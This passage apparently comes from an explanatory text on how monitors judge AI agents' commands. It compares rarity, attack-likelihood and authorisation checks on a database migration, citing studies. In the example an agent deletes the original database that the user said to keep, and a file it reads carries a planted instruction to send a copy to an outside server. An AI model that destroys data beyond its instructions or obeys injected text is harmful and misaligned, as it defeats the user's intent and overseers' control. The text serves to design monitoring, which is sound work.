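Checking that the user asked for an agent's action does not help if the user is the attacker. King and colleagues' data include sessions in which the user makes a harmful request disguised as an ordinary task. To catch these, the monitor also needs rules about what that user may do. The payroll clerk who copies salaries for a buyer would be just as hard to catch if an agent did the copying.

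### A first migration, judged three ways

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Move the shop database to db2, and keep the old one until I have checked the copy." No agent at the company has migrated a database before, but automated tests there create and delete small databases all day. The agent copies the database, restores it on the new server, and then deletes the original to clean up.

| Command | Judged by rarity | Judged by attack likelihood | Judged by authorisation |
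|---|---|---|---|
| `pg_dump -Fc shop > shop.dump` | Flag: new command | Suspicious: thieves copy databases | Allow: part of the move |
| `scp shop.dump db2:` | Flag: new sequence | More suspicious after the dump | Allow: the user named `db2` |
| `ssh db2 pg_restore -C -d postgres shop.dump` | Flag: new command | Less suspicious: a thief has little reason to restore the copy there | Allow: part of the move |
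| `dropdb shop` | Allow: tests run `dropdb` all day | Weak evidence: data thieves seldom need to delete the original | Block: the user said to keep it |

Flagging rare commands gives the wrong result for all four. It flags the three that the user wanted and allows the one that could destroy the shop's data. A detector that also scored the database's name might flag that one, because the tests never delete `shop`, but it would still flag the other three.

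Attack likelihood does better on the first three. Suppose that 5% of attacks and 0.01% of benign sessions contain a database dump followed by a copy to another machine. The likelihood ratio is 500, which raises the odds of an attack from 1:50,000 to 1:100. The session deserves a look if someone has time, but it is still about 99% likely to be harmless. The score helps little with `dropdb`, because the danger there is a mistake rather than an attack.

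Checking authorisation gives the right answer for every command, largely because the instruction is so clear. If the user had said only "move the shop database to db2", the monitor would have to decide whether moving includes deleting the original. Either answer could be wrong, so the agent should ask the user.

The three judgements also differ when an attacker is involved. Suppose a file that the agent reads during the migration contains a planted instruction to send a second copy to an outside server. That transfer gets a similar rarity score to the legitimate one to `db2`, since both are new. Its attack-likelihood score is higher because the data leaves the company, and an authorisation check blocks it because the user named only `db2`. If the user is the thief and asks for the outside copy, a monitor that checks only the request will allow it, but the rarity and attack-likelihood scores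 could still alert someone.

Even correct permission can become out of date. Suppose the user checks the copy and approves the deletion, but customers have placed orders in the old database since the dump. A check for any change would detect the orders, but it would also stop the deletion if someone had only edited a comment.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this difference on sixteen infrastructure operations, including a schema migration (a change to a database's structure). When a harmless change occurred just before an action, a check that the record's version number was unchanged blocked the action 80% of the time, while a check of the conditions that made the action safe never blocked it. Neither check let through an unsafe action under the conditions the researchers had specified.

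The second check missed all five extra hazards that had been left out of the safety conditions. In the migration, a rule that no orders may have arrived since the dump would protect the new orders, but not a monthly report that still reads from the old server, unless someone had included the report too.
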